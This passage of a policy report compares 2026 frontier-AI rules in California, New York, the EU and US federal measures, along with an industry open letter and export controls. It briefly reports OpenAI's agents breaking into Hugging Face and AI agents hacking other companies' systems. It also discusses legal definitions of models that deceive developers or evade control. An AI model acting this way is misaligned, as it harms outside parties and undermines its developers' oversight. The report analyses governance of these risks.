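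METR now examines both companies, which should help it notice when one has weaker safeguards than the other. It also means that a single nonprofit, which depends on the companies for access, does much of the outside checking. Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its investors or a government will act on them.

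## What governments require, and where their rules stop

Unlike METR, a government can fine a company or order its product off the market. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. These laws mostly require a company to write a safety policy, publish it and follow it, so the company still chooses its own thresholds. The American federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

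### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

*California SB 53* (2025) centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

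The definition covers help to a state weapons programme, because it does not depend on who receives the help. It may not cover an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign, however much labour the model saved, because the state hackers approved the main steps themselves, which is arguably meaningful oversight. The definition doesn't mention automated AI research, so a company has to consider it only as a route to one of the listed harms.

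California requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased model weights. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore fine a company for violating its framework, but not because the framework is weak. When Anthropic announced in November that its research threshold had been met, the main legal consequence was that it had to do what its own policy required.

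SB 53 also applies to models that a company uses only internally. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would cover Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. But the public may learn nothing from them, because they are exempt from the state's public-records law.

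The rules on incidents have a larger gap. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence agency could therefore copy a company's best model without the company having to report it. Loss of control also counts only if it leads to death or injury, so OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without meeting that condition. That incident would have to qualify under a narrower provision, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

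New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after lawmakers replaced much of the original with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

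New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The office could use them to make the requirements more specific without new legislation.

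### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a company can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. The Act does not define systemic risk by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

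The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess four risks: the kinds of weapons California lists, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattack, the Code covers models that make attacks easier for beginners and models that significantly increase the impact malicious actors can have. The Code doesn't name states, but the second category covers help to them, because a state that already has experts would gain mainly in impact.

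The Code lists self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI without human direction, among the possible causes of humans losing control of AI. It doesn't specify how much automation of AI research is too much. Signatories define their own risk levels and promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

The Act applies once a company puts a model on the EU market. Its preamble excludes models that are used only internally and are not essential to a product or service for others. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a released one, which is how companies now use some of their strongest models.

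| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue for the strictest duties | More than $500 million | The same | No minimum |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | No number |
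| Help to states | Not named, but expert-level weapons help counts | The same | Not named, but greater impact for any malicious actor counts |
| Automated AI research | Not named | Not named | Named as a cause of lost control |
| Models used only internally | Included | Included | Mostly excluded |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

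A company with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A large developer could easily afford California's fines, so the state's law probably works mainly through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit.

### Federal testing and the executive order

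The federal body that tests frontier models is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The government recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

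Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST (2026), which houses the center. Classified testing gives the center an advantage over METR and other nonprofits in judging how much a model would help a state, because much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons or state hacking is secret. But companies take part voluntarily, and no capability level triggers a test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the center's duties are not set out in law.

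The US center for AI safety is also short of money and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings, while others think the closer connection could bring more attention and funding.

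On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a federal threshold based on cyberattack ability. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licensing of new models.

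Even a 30-day delay can be expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in June that a company recoups much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts four months, 30 days is a quarter of it. The cost is lower if the government gets access while the company is finishing its own tests.

The government and the main AI companies agreed on the details in August, but the White House had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the government considers dangerous, and for companies to train their models for the test. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, crossed the government's threshold. Smaller developers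 were unhappy with the secrecy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

The reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems led to another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By early November the government had not explained how it would check whether they kept these promises.

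### The bills in Congress

Two Republican senators, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, have been negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would impose a "duty of care", requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was doing so, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

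Semafor quotes Cruz as saying the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". His description would cover the weapons threshold, but it leaves out cyberattacks and automated research. The negotiators have not published a compute figure or a level of harm.

In July, Klobuchar promised to advance the bill immediately after the August recess. By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz expected no committee vote until after the November election. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

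In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, soon after the executive order. Developers would have to publish a safety report before each new frontier model, report accidents to CAISI and accept audits by organisations that CAISI licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Each violation would cost $1 million. Some in the industry object that the audits could expose trade secrets. In July, Obernolte prepared a separate bill on federal oversight, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

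| Federal measure | What triggers it | What follows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISSI | A company's agreement | Government tests, some of them classified | Under way, voluntary |
| June executive order | A secret score for cyberattack ability | Up to 30 days of early government access | Agreed in August, voluntary |
| White House accord | No capability level | Internal controls and outside evaluators | Signed, voluntary |
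| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | Catastrophic risk; no public number | Proof of reasonable care, and power to block a model | Talks stalled in September |
| Great American AI Act | A new frontier model, or an accident | Safety reports, audits and fines | House draft |

Replacing state laws with a weaker federal law would be a bad trade. SB 53's rules on models used only inside a company, including the quarterly summaries, are already in force and could disappear unless Congress replaced them. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to let states go further than Congress. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. The companies' argument for a single national law is stronger if that law includes what the states already require.

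### The open letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signers want to be able to slow AI development that AI itself carries out.

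SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it expects that research may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world needs to slow it, and that it wants the American government to lead work on how to do so.

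The case for government involvement is that each company fears stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Each still does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so they end up in the race that neither wanted. A rule that binds both would solve this. A private agreement to slow down could also break competition law, which gives companies a practical reason to involve the government.

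Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork laid in advance, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The argument is persuasive for automated research, which could easily outpace a government that had not yet designed its inspections.

Some critics suspect that the signers want rules that keep out smaller competitors, or that they are advertising how powerful their products are. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the letter, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signers he knows are sincere, and that some of the suspicion may come from fear that they are right. That addresses the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can still support a rule that favours their employers. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking of companies would benefit the leaders whatever their employees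 intended. Whether it did so would depend on details such as whether small developers could afford the inspections.

The American government can bind only companies under its jurisdiction, so a slowdown in the United States would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of national rules

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November. To limit misuse, the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

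The new model would have gained 57.5 points without the filtering, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The rest probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material, and a state's hackers have plenty of it. The score does not show that Kimi could defeat well-defended systems, which a model must be able to do to reach OpenAI's Critical level. But a state that wants help with more ordinary attacks no longer needs to steal an American model or hide its purpose from an American company.

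National laws can do little about this. The EU's rules apply to foreign models on its market, and its partial exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. The Commission could order a company to withdraw such a model, but it could not recover copies already downloaded. California's strictest duties would not apply to a foreign developer with less than $500 million in revenue, no matter how capable its model was.

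American companies use Chinese models too. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as their examples. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

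A ban on buying Chinese models could protect the government's own systems, but it would not stop attackers from using those models. American open models would give companies an alternative, but strong enough ones would create the same problem, because their developers could not withdraw them after release either.

### What export controls can and cannot limit

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of unpublished model weights from training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration cancelled it that May. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than the restrictions had previously allowed.

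Chip controls are better suited to the research threshold than to the weapons threshold. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running one for a single weapons programme takes far fewer, and a state can download a model that someone else trained. Automated research needs chips throughout, both to run experiments and to run the AI systems doing the research.

The square-root rule for labour and computing power gives a rough estimate of how much losing chips would slow research. If people do the research, halving the chips available for experiments slows improvement in methods by about 29%, because √0.5 is about 0.71. If AI does all the research on the same chips, halving them halves both the labour and the experiments, so methods improve half as fast. Chip controls would therefore matter more as research became more automated, even if they had seemed disappointing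 before.

Chinese developers can reduce the disadvantage by training on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. This requires less research and no stolen weights. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Amodei also warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States, though his company says it has never supported a ban on open models.

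### Whether controls slow rivals or speed up a race

Supporters of controls argue that a lead gives American developers time to build safeguards. If they are a year ahead, they could in theory pause for six months to do so and still be first. The controls also limit how many automated researchers a rival can run, so they slow the rival most when a speed-up would be most dangerous.

Critics reply that a rival government will see controls as evidence that the United States intends to stay ahead permanently. That gives the rival a reason to spend more on its own chips, make its methods more efficient and distrust any proposal to slow down together. It may also consider sabotage, as in the deterrence argument. American companies, told that they must win, may use their lead to develop AI even faster.

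Kimi is evidence for part of each view. The best Chinese open models are still some months behind the best American ones, so the controls may have helped preserve a gap, although the Americans also had more money and an earlier start. But the controls did not prevent a large jump in hacking ability within one generation. Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Its government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of the race.

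On balance, controls on the largest supplies of chips seem worth keeping for the research threshold, because a rival needs chips continuously to automate AI research. But a lead of several months only makes people safer if companies use it for security and testing, rather than to automate research sooner.

Governments can also reach agreements while controls are in place. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover AI that helps build weapons or automates research. An agreement on automated research would be harder to check, because the work looks like ordinary computing from outside. Each side would need to know how many chips the other had and how it was using its largest data centres. Both would have to accept inspectors at companies that currently conceal such details even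 from their own governments.
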